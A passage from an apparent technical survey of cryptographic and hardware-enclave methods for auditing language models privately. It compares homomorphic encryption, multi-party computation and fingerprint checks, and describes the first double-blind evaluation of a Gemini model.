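| Attention output matrix | Ciphertext × weights | Bootstrap from 0 to 7 | 0.06 |
| Addition and normalization | Polynomials | 6 | 0.01 |
| First feed-forward matrices | Ciphertext × weights | 3 | 0.34 |
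| SiLU | Polynomials | Bootstrap from 0 to 13 | 0.01 |
| Last feed-forward matrix | Ciphertext × weights | 1 | 0.14 |
| Addition and normalization | Polynomials | Bootstrap from 0 to 7 | 0.01 |
| This token's share of processing the prompt | | | 0.38 |
| All bootstraps | | | 1.78 |
| Total | | | 3.02 |

The nonlinear steps take little time apart from bootstrapping, but they cause most of the bootstraps. Cachemir's softmax needs 43 successive multiplications, so the owner also has to bootstrap several times inside it. Bootstraps take 59% of the layer's time. All 32 layers together take 97 seconds per token.

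The cache in the table holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, so that the owner doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Ordinary language models also keep such a cache, but here it stays encrypted and takes about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. Yu and colleagues estimate that generating text on a CPU would take 67 times as long with THOR's methods as with Cachemir, and 49 times as long with those of MOAI, another system built for BERT. Most of the difference comes from the cache.

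### Polynomials for softmax and normalization

CKKS can only add and multiply, so designers replace softmax, normalization and SiLU with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range of inputs.

Outside that range, the result can be very wrong. A simple approximation of e^x is 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6. At x = −1 it gives 0.33, close to the correct 0.37, but at x = −10 it gives −126 instead of 0.00005. A wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications. In the general bound that Fan and colleagues use, the degree sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to the width of the range.

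Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, and the range has to include them. In one late layer of Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues found softmax inputs with a standard deviation of less than 6 but a maximum of 67.5. Direct approximations like the one above, which some earlier systems used, fail over a range this wide. THEMIS reduces the largest values by mixing the numbers in each vector before the nonlinear steps, and changes the weights to match, so the model still computes the same function.

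Softmax allows a further trick. The owner divides all scores by a power of two, applies softmax to these small numbers, and then repeatedly squares the results and rescales them to add up to one. Each round has the same effect as doubling the scores:

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

Squaring the shares that softmax gives and rescaling them to sum to 1 produces the shares for scores twice as large. For example, shares of 1/3 and 2/3 have squares of 1/9 and 4/9, which rescale to 1/5 and 4/5. THEMIS needs two rounds in most layers and five in the last.

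Division also works by repeating a step, which multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 2 minus the bottom. Starting from 1/0.5, this gives 1.5/0.75, then 1.875/0.9375, then about 1.992/0.996. The bottom approaches 1, so the top approaches the answer, 2. The method works only if the bottom starts between 0 and 2, so the owner has to scale the encrypted number into that range without seeing it.

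The average loss of accuracy is small. Fan and colleagues found that the polynomials raised the model's perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short texts. They ran this test without encryption and report no perplexity for the encrypted model. In a separate test, three encrypted runs all gave the expected next token. Yu and colleagues saw no change in perplexity, and accuracy on a paraphrase-recognition test rose from 71.3% to 71.6%.

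Unusual inputs are a bigger concern for an auditor. Fan and colleagues set the ranges by running ordinary text through the model and adding a 20% margin. Prompts written to break a model's safeguards may push some values outside those ranges, and the owner can't tell when this happens because the values are encrypted. Jayashankar and colleagues list robustness to adversarial inputs as future work. Until someone tests it, an odd answer to an encrypted prompt could come from the model or from the approximation.

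### How fast encrypted models run

Some papers report how long a model takes to process a prompt, and others report how long it takes to generate each further token. A multiple-choice question needs only the first token of the answer, so the prompt time is the one that matters. For a written answer, generating the further tokens soon takes most of the time. At Cachemir's speed, 100 tokens would take 2.7 hours.

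Cerium and TurboFHE spread the work over several GPUs. Cerium compiles a program of CKKS operations into code for the GPUs, but its users have to decide how to divide the work. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides it automatically, using measured speeds for each operation and each connection between GPUs. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents AR-HE.

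| System | Model | Task | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128-token input | 1 A100 | 602 s |
| MOAI | BERT-base | 128-token input | 1 H200 | 141 s |
| TurboFHE | BERT-base | 128-token input | 1 A100 | 24.6 s |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 370 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128-token prompt | 8 B200 | 43 s |
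| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128-token prompt | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | One more token | 1 A100 | 97 s |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | 32-token prompt | 1 H100 | about 4,630 s |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | One more token | 1 H100 | 544 s |

Progress has been fast. TurboFHE runs THOR's BERT program about 24 times as fast as THOR reported on the same type of GPU. But encryption still slows models down greatly. One B200 processes the Llama prompt in 0.02 seconds without encryption, while Cerium takes 43 seconds on eight B200s, or about 17,000 times as much GPU time. TurboFHE takes 94.5 seconds on one H100, about 3,000 times the 0.03 seconds that Jayashankar and colleagues measured for that GPU without encryption.

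Adding GPUs gives diminishing returns. With eight GPUs instead of one, TurboFHE processes the Llama prompt only 3.7 to 4 times as fast. Normalization and softmax contain chains of bootstraps, each of which has to wait for the previous one. Splitting a single bootstrap over eight H100s makes it run only 1.6 times as fast as on one, because the GPUs have to exchange data partway through. On RTX 4090s, which have slower connections, TurboFHE's planner leaves each bootstrap on a single GPU.

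### Why a small model can take longer

AR-HE takes more than five times as long per token to run GPT-2 small as Cachemir takes to run Llama-3-8B, even though GPT-2 small has only about a 65th as many weights and AR-HE used a newer GPU.

The two systems leave different steps to the client, which in an audit is the auditor. With Cachemir, the client supplies each next token, so to generate text the auditor would have to decrypt the scores, choose a token, encrypt its vector and send that back. With AR-HE, the server chooses the token under encryption. It computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the highest-scoring token and a 0 for every other, then multiplies this list by the model's table of token vectors to get the chosen token's encrypted vector. The choice stays hidden from the server, and the client can stay offline until the text is finished.

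This extra step explains very little of the gap. Kanpak and Unat calculate that leaving token selection to the client would save 2.2% of the server's time.

Bootstraps take up most of AR-HE's running time. Each token needs 1,072 of them at 368 milliseconds each, or about 395 of the 544 seconds. Cachemir spends about 57 seconds per token on bootstraps, which would be roughly 450 bootstraps if each took 126 milliseconds, its longest bootstrap time. In AR-HE, 480 of the bootstraps come from the feed-forward steps. The system splits the wide feed-forward vectors into four pieces and approximates the activation function with a polynomial of degree 47, which takes ten bootstraps per piece in each of the 12 layers. Cachemir fits the whole vector for a token into one ciphertext.

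AR-HE also bootstraps a ciphertext whenever its level is too low for the next stage, instead of searching for the schedule that takes the least computation. With this fixed rule, a formula gives the number of bootstraps before the run starts. Without optimizations, a token would need 11,751 bootstraps and take 4,715 seconds. Kanpak and Unat cut the time to 544 seconds by skipping work that can't affect the output, packing several values together before each bootstrap, and caching keys and values.

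The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues added up the times of separate steps, while Kanpak and Unat ran the whole process. They used random weights, which do not affect the speed but make it impossible to judge the quality of the text from the output. On three prompts with a smaller model, AR-HE matched the unencrypted model on 24 of 24 tokens, 16 of 16, and 5 of 8. Kanpak and Unat traced one type of mismatch to a division inside softmax, where the error from a bootstrap was too large relative to a number that shrinks as the text gets longer.

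For an audit, it is probably better for the auditor to choose the tokens. AR-HE always takes the highest-scoring token, and someone has to fix the length of the answer in advance because the server can't see when the model has finished. An auditor who chooses the tokens can sample at random and stop when the model has finished. But the auditor needs the table of token vectors, which in Llama-3-8B contains about 525 million of the model's 8 billion weights. The client in THEMIS also uses this table to prepare the prompt. An owner who wanted to keep the table secret would have to do the lookup under encryption.

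### Giving the auditor encrypted weights

Encrypted weights would in principle suit white-box audits better, because the auditor could compute activations and gradients on its own machines and keep its methods private. But the available measurements don't cover this arrangement, and there are reasons to expect it to be slower.

After the first layer, nearly every multiplication by a weight would involve two ciphertexts, which takes 4.6 times as long as multiplication with only one in Cachemir at level 13. Encryption would also hide the patterns that Cerium uses to compress the weights. An auditor who searches for an attack step by step has to read the gradients, which requires the owner's help each time.

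Decryption is also dangerous for the owner. Suppose the auditor holds the toy ciphertext (9,219, 4,321) and the owner reports the exact decrypted value, 702. The auditor then knows that 4,321·s = 702 − 9,219 modulo 10,000, whose only solution is s = 123. Real CKKS has the same weakness, because exact decrypted results can reveal the key to someone who has the ciphertexts. In this setting, the key would decrypt the whole model. The known fix is to add extra random noise to every result before releasing it. The owner would also have to check that a supposed test result is not a block of weights.

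The same problem can arise in reverse when the auditor encrypts the prompts. Kanpak and Unat's security proof does not cover a client that publishes decrypted answers or lets them influence its next request, and auditors routinely do both. They would need to add noise as well, or at least use a fresh key for each run.

Splitting the decryption key between the owner and the auditor would prevent either from decrypting alone. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post by a self-described beginner in the field, proposes this for encrypted test questions. A program would compare the encrypted answers with the correct ones, and the two parties would jointly decrypt only the final score. The auditor would not learn which questions the model got wrong, and the owner would not see the questions. The post calls the scheme impractical because every dataset would need its own scoring program and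 every model would need a new key. With encrypted weights, a split key would also stop the owner from reading the auditor's results, but both would still have to agree on what to decrypt.

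## Splitting the computation between parties

In multi-party computation, the owner and the auditor run the model together. Every secret number stays split into random-looking parts, and neither side can work out the number from its own part. This requires much less computation than homomorphic encryption, but the parties have to exchange a lot of data.

This arrangement can give mutual privacy, and in principle it could cover some white-box tests. An auditor with a classifier that reads a model's activations could enter the classifier as a secret input, and the parties could apply it to the hidden activations with one more multiplication. The owner would know that the auditor was using a classifier but not what it was built to detect. The published measurements cover only ordinary inference.

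### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

The simplest kind of secret sharing splits a number into two shares that add up to it. In this example, sums wrap around at 100. To share the number 5, the auditor picks a random number from 0 to 99, in this case 62, gives it to the owner and keeps 43, because 62 + 43 = 105, which wraps around to 5. Every number was equally likely to be picked, so the owner's share reveals nothing about the 5. The owner shares a weight of 7 in the same way, keeping 18 and giving the auditor 89.

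The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. The owner adds 62 and 18 to get 80, and the auditor adds 43 and 89 to get 132, which becomes 32 because only the last two digits are kept. Adding 80 and 32 gives 112, which becomes 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

Multiplication is harder because the product includes terms such as 62 · 89, which combine a share from each party. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. All three are split into shares in advance so that neither party knows their values.

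| Number | Owner's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 62 | 43 |
| y = 7 | 18 | 89 |
| a = 3 | 71 | 32 |
| b = 4 | 40 | 64 |
| c = 12 | 50 | 62 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The owner gets 91 and 78, and the auditor gets 11 and 25.
2. They exchange these results and add them up. Both now know that x − a = 2 and y − b = 3. This tells them nothing about x and y, since they don't know a and b.
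3. The product is xy = (a + 2)(b + 3) = c + 2b + 3a + 2·3. With the real values, this is 12 + 2·4 + 3·3 + 2·3 = 35.
4. Each party works out this formula on its own shares, and only the owner adds the final 2·3. The owner gets 50 + 2·40 + 3·71 + 6 = 349, or 49. The auditor gets 62 + 2·64 + 3·32 = 286, or 86. Together these make 135, or 35.

Each triple can be used only once. If the parties used the same a for another number x′, they would see both x − a and x′ − a, and could calculate the difference between the secrets x and x′.

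The method also works for whole matrices, using random matrices A and B and their product C. Multiplying two matrices then takes a single exchange of messages regardless of their size, though larger matrices require sending more data.

As in other protocols, the numbers are scaled integers, so the parties have to drop some digits after each multiplication. The quick way is for each party to round its own share, as the widely used library CrypTen does. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that this is insecure. The system it presents for language models, also called Sigma, uses a slower, secure method.

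### Why nonlinear steps need so many messages

Suppose the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. The owner's 62 and the auditor's 43 add up to 105, which wraps around to 5, a positive number. If the auditor held 13 instead, the total would be 75, which stands for −25. The owner holds 62 in both cases, so it can't tell from its share alone whether the number is positive. The auditor can't tell from its own share either.

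To find the sign, the parties must add the two shares bit by bit without revealing them. Each step that combines two hidden bits is a small multiplication that requires its own exchange of messages. Some of these steps can run at the same time, but even a method that combines the bits in pairs takes about six successive exchanges for a 64-bit number.

Softmax is worse because the software must first find the largest score and subtract it from the others to keep the exponentials small. With 128 scores, comparing them in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair takes seven rounds, or about 40 successive exchanges, before the first exponential. The software then computes the exponentials, a sum and a division, and repeats the process in the next layer.

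Most research on private inference therefore focuses on simplifying the nonlinear steps, as Das, Azad and Saxena explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026).

### Preparing the nonlinear steps in advance

Function secret sharing replaces most of these exchanges with material that the parties receive beforehand. Suppose a trusted helper, called a dealer, picks the random mask 30 for a number x and gives each party a share of the mask. If x turns out to be 5 during the computation, each party adds its share of the mask to its share of x, and together they reveal the total, 35. Anyone who doesn't know the mask can learn nothing about x from this total.

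The dealer knows the mask but not x. Before the computation, it writes a table with 100 entries, in which entry 35 is ReLU(5), entry 36 is ReLU(6), and so on. It splits every entry into two shares and gives each party a table with one share of each entry. Each party then looks up entry 35 in its own table and gets a share of ReLU(5) without sending another message.

Sigma uses numbers of about 50 bits, for which such a table would need about 10^15 entries. Function secret sharing compresses the two tables into short keys. Each party runs its key on the revealed number to get its share of the result. If the function is zero everywhere except at one secret point, a key for a 50-bit input takes about 725 bytes by Gupta and colleagues' formula. Sigma builds its comparisons and table lookups from keys of this kind.

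Sigma breaks more complicated functions into parts to keep the tables small. SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, is nearly equal to ReLU outside the range −16 to 16, so Sigma computes ReLU with a comparison and looks up the difference in a table of 1,024 entries. For exponentials, it splits a 16-bit input into two halves and multiplies the results of two lookups, which replaces a table of 65,536 entries with two of 256.

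*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reduces every nonlinear operation on a single number to at most one batch of comparisons and one lookup, followed by a few multiplications. On BERT and GPT-style models, this made the online phase, in which the parties run the model, 19% to 33% shorter than Sigma's and the keys 20% to 24% smaller.

The parties still have to exchange many messages. Ma and colleagues' estimates of BERT's running time on two networks with different delays imply about 1,100 successive exchanges for one pass through its 12 layers. The exchanges would add less than a tenth of a second on a local network with a 0.05-millisecond delay, but more than a minute between distant cities with a 60-millisecond delay.

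The keys also take up a lot of space because each one works only once. For a text of 128 tokens, Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, applies SiLU about 45 million times. Each key takes up 1.46 kilobytes in Sigma's version for ordinary processors, so the keys for this function alone would take up 66 gigabytes.

### Who could be the helper in an audit

Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee need only the owner and the auditor, and use homomorphic encryption to multiply by the weights. Puma spreads the computation over three servers, while Sigma and FuseFSS use two parties and a dealer. Das and colleagues point out that these extra parties reduce the overhead of the nonlinear steps, so two systems that report the same overhead may offer different security.

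The dealer never sees a prompt or a weight, but it knows every mask. In Sigma, each party masks its own inputs and sends the result to the other, so the auditor holds a masked copy of all the weights and the owner holds a masked copy of the prompts. The dealer could expose the model by giving the masks to the auditor, or the tests by giving them to the owner. If it had kept its files, it could do this years after the audit without anyone else noticing, whereas guards at a secure room can search a visitor for a copy.

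The dealer could be a cloud company, a second audit firm or a government institute. A cloud company has the machines, but it may be an investor in the model's owner or one of its competitors. A second audit firm may depend on the same clients as the first. A government institute seems better placed, because it can store the keys securely and has less commercial interest in the result. But in cross-border audits, where a secure room is also hardest to arrange, the owner might not trust a foreign government's institute, and the auditor might not trust one from the owner's country.

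The parties could replace the dealer with another two-party protocol that generates the keys. Gupta and colleagues mention this option but don't use it. The parties would no longer have to trust a dealer, but they would have to do more computation and exchange more data before each audit.

Sigma and FuseFSS also assume semi-honest parties. Mosformer (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects against malicious ones, and its online speed on BERT and GPT-2 is comparable to that of leading semi-honest systems. But this kind of protection only forces the parties to compute correctly with the inputs they supply. An owner could still supply the weights of a better-behaved model, so the auditor needs a separate check that the weights belong to the model being audited.

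### Measured speeds

Progress has been fast since Iron, one of the first systems for transformers, in 2022. Iron needed over a hundred gigabytes of traffic for BERT models, according to Gupta and colleagues. *Puma* (2023) reports in its title secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes. That was the time for each generated token, with three semi-honest servers, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). BumbleBee later ran the same model with only two parties.

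The table lists the online phase and the preparation separately where the sources report them that way. Ma and colleagues ran BOLT and BumbleBee themselves, on ordinary processors, and call the results a best effort. They also reran Sigma on the same GPUs as FuseFSS.

| System and model | Parties | Tokens in the text | Online time | Traffic | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT, BERT | Two | 128 | 295–354 s | 58 GB | No separate figure |
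| BumbleBee, BERT | Two | 128 | 290 s | – | No separate figure |
| Sigma, Llama-2-7B | Two and a dealer | 128 | 23 s | 12 GB | Not included |
| Sigma, Llama-2-13B | Two and a dealer | 128 | 38 s | 19 GB | Not included |
| Sigma, LLaMA-7B (rerun) | Two and a dealer | 64 | 10.9 s | – | 6.4 s, 146 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS, LLaMA-7B | Two and a dealer | 64 | 8.9 s | – | 5.1 s, 134 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Two and a dealer | 64 | 10.6 s | – | 6.6 s, 160 GB of keys |

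These rows are hard to compare. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and could directly compare the published results of only one of the 1,891 possible pairs. In 49 of the papers, the reported gains came partly from better cryptography and partly from other changes, such as using simpler models or faster hardware, or not counting some of the overhead.

Gupta and colleagues connected their two machines with a very good link (9.4 gigabits per second, with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds). At 305 megabits per second, 12 gigabytes of traffic would take at least two and a half minutes. An auditor using Sigma would therefore have to put a machine close to the owner's, perhaps in the same data centre.

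Gupta and colleagues report that secure inference with their system, Sigma, takes 73 times as long as ordinary inference for a model with 7 billion weights. This figure understates the overhead because it leaves out the preparation and uses a slow ordinary run, which took 0.37 seconds. An H100 can process a prompt of this length with a similar model in about 0.03 seconds. The gap is also wider when the model writes text. Ordinary software caches earlier tokens and can produce each new one in a few hundredths of a second, whereas Sigma takes about 22 seconds, so the overhead is closer to a thousand times.

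FuseFSS generates the keys in about five seconds, but delivering 134 gigabytes of them at 9.4 gigabits per second would take one to two minutes, far longer than the online phase. The results for 16, 32 and 64 tokens suggest that LLaMA-7B needs a fixed 48 gigabytes or so of keys, plus about 1.4 gigabytes for each token. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the fixed part is about 57 gigabytes. Both fixed parts come to roughly seven bytes per weight, so the fixed part probably grows with the size of the model. Unless the parties can reuse it, even a system with a cache would need tens of gigabytes of fresh keys for every new token.

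Sigma's 13 billion weights remain the record for model size in the survey by Das and colleagues, which covers work up to July 2026. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) leaves multi-party computation out of its near-term design because the communication scales poorly with model size. It suggests running the language model in a hardware enclave and using multi-party computation only for small sensitive steps, such as adding up scores.

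### Hiding which expert runs

In a mixture-of-experts model, FlashProve can skip the experts that a token doesn't use, because the owner sees the prompt anyway. When the prompt is secret, the choice of expert has to be secret too. Some experts may mostly process computer code and others medical terms, so an owner who saw which ones ran would learn something about every token.

The obvious solution is to run all the experts and secretly keep only the right one's result. But with 128 experts and one chosen per token, this takes 128 times as much computation in that part of the model, which eliminates the savings that experts are meant to provide.

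*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) selects the expert's weights first and runs only that expert. If three experts have the values 4, 9 and 2 in the same position of their weight matrices, and the router picks the second, the selected matrix has 9 in that position.

1. The parties compute the router's choice on shared numbers, which gives them shares of the list (0, 1, 0).
2. The owner receives this list in encrypted form and multiplies each expert's weight by its entry. The sum is 4·0 + 9·1 + 2·0 = 9, but the owner sees only an encrypted number.
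3. The owner does the same for every other weight. The result is an encrypted copy of the second expert, and the owner doesn't know which expert it is.
4. The parties run this one expert on the token.

Steps 2 and 3 involve all the experts' weights, but the owner can do them without sending messages. Step 4 multiplies encrypted weights by the token's encrypted numbers, which takes more work than if the weights were readable. With many experts, this is still much less work than running all of them.

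Shen and colleagues tested a version of Switch-Base with 128 experts and 7 billion weights on an eight-token input. The times below include preparation.

| System | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 400 Mbit/s | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 35.5 min | 143.8 min | 86.7 GB |
| BumbleBee | 32.3 min | 34.9 min | 19.1 GB |
| SecMoE | 12.1 min | 14.7 min | 2.9 GB |

SecMoE's traffic hardly depends on the number of experts, and was 2.2 gigabytes with 16 experts. Its running time, however, grows from 7.4 minutes with 32 experts to 12.1 minutes with 128 on the faster network, although each token still uses only one expert.

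SecMoE needs no helper, so in that respect it suits an audit better than Sigma, but it takes many minutes for a very short text. It also assumes semi-honest parties and a single expert per token, while many newer models use several. Shen and colleagues could not test 256 experts because their machines ran out of memory.

### Checking the weights without a proof

An owner who can't see the prompt can't tell a real question from a test of whether it is using the right model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check the model with little extra computation. The method relies on logits, the scores a model gives to every token in its vocabulary.

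1. A trusted party runs the model on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the logits.
2. The auditor picks one of these sequences and hides its tokens at random positions in the prompt. A setting in the attention step makes the hidden tokens and the real ones ignore each other, so the answer doesn't change.
3. The model processes everything together under the privacy protocol.
4. The auditor compares the logits at the hidden positions with the published ones.

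Comparing logits can reveal even small changes to a model. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between two sets of logits for several Llama and Qwen models. Rounding differences between honest runs came to at most 10.9. A single step of fine-tuning changed the total by at least 471, and compressing the weights to 8 bits changed it by at least 3,499. A limit of 15 to 20 therefore separates an honest run from even a lightly retrained model, which random checks of intermediate values are likely to miss.

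But in multi-party computation the owner can see where each token's numbers are, even though it can't read them. The owner could skip a token and hope it isn't one of the hidden three. With 128 real tokens, skipping one at random would go unnoticed 98% of the time.

The second version of the method therefore marks the real tokens too. The auditor picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into the vectors of all the real tokens. A small trained program later recognises the pattern in the model's final output for each token about 99% of the time. The noise doesn't make the model's predictions worse. An owner who skips a token has to guess the pattern and has at most a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly.

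This guarantee is much weaker than that of a zero-knowledge proof, and the check can fail even when the owner is honest. If the program recognises the pattern at each position with 99% probability, and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake in about 72% of 128-token texts. An auditor would have to accept a few mismatches, which would make it easier for a dishonest owner to cheat.

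The method also fails if all the parties running the protocol collude. Because the logits are public, an owner could try to build a model that reproduces them but behaves differently on longer texts. The experiments cover smaller, compressed and retrained models, but not a model designed to pass the check.

In tests with Llama-2-7B, the new method with Sigma took 22 seconds per token, while zkLLM took 370 seconds to prove one. For replies of up to 100 tokens, the new method was 15 to 17 times faster than zkLLM. The 22 seconds are close to Sigma's online time, so they appear to exclude key preparation. Pal and colleagues also report almost the same speed on a slow network, but that figure seems to include only the time to send the prompt, not the time to transfer Sigma's 12 gigabytes of traffic.

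Newer provers have largely removed the fingerprint method's speed advantage. A 100-token reply takes 38 minutes with Sigma, whereas Sable can prove 4,096 tokens for a much larger model in a minute and a half, though without hiding the model's weights. The fingerprint method's lasting advantage is that the owner doesn't see the prompt.

Using it in an audit would require changes, because Pal and colleagues assume that the weights are public. If the weights were secret, their owner would have to compute the reference logits. Pal and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof to make the logits trustworthy, and the owner could use one to prove once that the logits match its commitment. The auditor could then check many secret prompts against the same list of logits. But the published logits would reveal something about the weights, and the auditor would also need the model's last matrix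 to turn final vectors into logits.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that also depends on public weights. A user sends secret prompts to two servers, which may be malicious but must not collude, and checks the results with information published by the model's owner. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than Sigma, and a user needs only 179 megabytes of local storage to run Llama 2-70B. It could help an auditor test an open model on rented machines without revealing the questions, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to keep the weights secret.

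## Hardware enclaves in place of cryptographic protocols

A hardware enclave replaces most of the mathematics in these protocols with trust in a chip. The model computes on unencrypted numbers at close to its normal speed, inside a region that the machine's operator should not be able to read. The owner sends its weights there, the auditor sends its tests, and neither sees what the other sent. The first audit of a company's secret weights to give both sides this privacy took place in 2026 and used an enclave.

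Companies are also interested in enclaves for their own security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes them as a way to protect weights even from attackers who have broken into the servers.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Current servers mostly use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Intel's older SGX protects a single program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders can check that such an enclave is safe to use.

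1. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
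3. Each layer of software, from the firmware to the operating system to the program itself, hashes the next one before handing over control. These hashes are the measurements, and changing any layer changes them.
4. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurements and a public key that the enclave has just generated. This signed report is the attestation.
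5. The auditor checks the signature and the random number, which shows that the report is fresh, and compares the measurements with the expected ones. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the tests with the enclave's public key and sends them.
6. The owner makes the same checks before sending the weights.

The report has to include the public key because otherwise an ordinary computer could forward a genuine report from an enclave elsewhere and then read the secrets itself.

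Large models also need GPUs. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a protected mode with its own attestation, and the GPU and the processor's enclave encrypt the data they exchange.

In effect, a signature replaces the zero-knowledge proof. Making or checking the signature takes very little time, however large the model. But anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign false attestations, whereas a proof is convincing even if the prover built the computer.

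### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

A measurement is a fingerprint of the program in an enclave and doesn't show what that program does. The chip will sign a valid attestation even for a program that sends every test prompt to the model's owner, so the auditor needs to know which program the measurement belongs to.

An auditor can't confirm what an enclave is running from the published source code alone, because the enclave runs a compiled version. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. The files then have different hashes, and the auditor can't tell whether the difference is innocent or comes from a hidden change. A reproducible build removes these differences, so that anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file with the same hash. Not every auditor has to rebuild the software,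 because a single person who does so and gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitute.

The auditor also has to trust that the published code is safe. An enclave that allows remote logins, for example, would let an administrator change the program after the chip had measured it. Designers therefore use a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and restrict what programs can send out. A bug in any layer could still expose the secrets.

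Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, because their code is secret. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable, since users already rely on the maker for the signature. These layers are also the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to target one auditor.

### Two early prototypes

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that used public stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

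The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and most of the remaining time was spent agreeing on the computation and approving it. Both sides could see the model's architecture, and they relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to verify the attestations. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

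Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended the method to the model's customers.

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the owner can have an enclave quantize it and attest that the smaller version came from the original.
2. The owner loads the model into an enclave and the auditor loads the tests. The enclave runs them and signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the tests and the result. The statement goes into a public log.
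3. Customers use the model through another enclave, which compares the hash of its weights with the log and stops if they differ. It signs each answer together with the audit result.

This ties the audited model to the one on sale, as a proof against a commitment would, but without requiring a proof for every answer. However, if the owner quantizes the model for the audit and sells the original, customers still have to take it on trust that the two behave alike.

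The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's cloud, using enclaves that had no GPU. The table compares it with the same model outside an enclave and with a 16-bit version on a GPU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
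| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without an enclave. It cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that ratio matches the four-core setup without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Nearly all of this overhead comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce it to about five times.

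### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first test with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask and colleagues give the details in a technical report. The model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single 80 GB H100 in a Google Cloud machine that used Intel's TDX.

Two organisations tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

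Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps, which OpenMined's program PySyft coordinates.

1. The owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only privilege this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side requests an attestation.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise with. For ordinary questions and answers, the owner can simply name a standard interface.
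5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews the visible code. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list, and both sides approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever the parties have agreed on.

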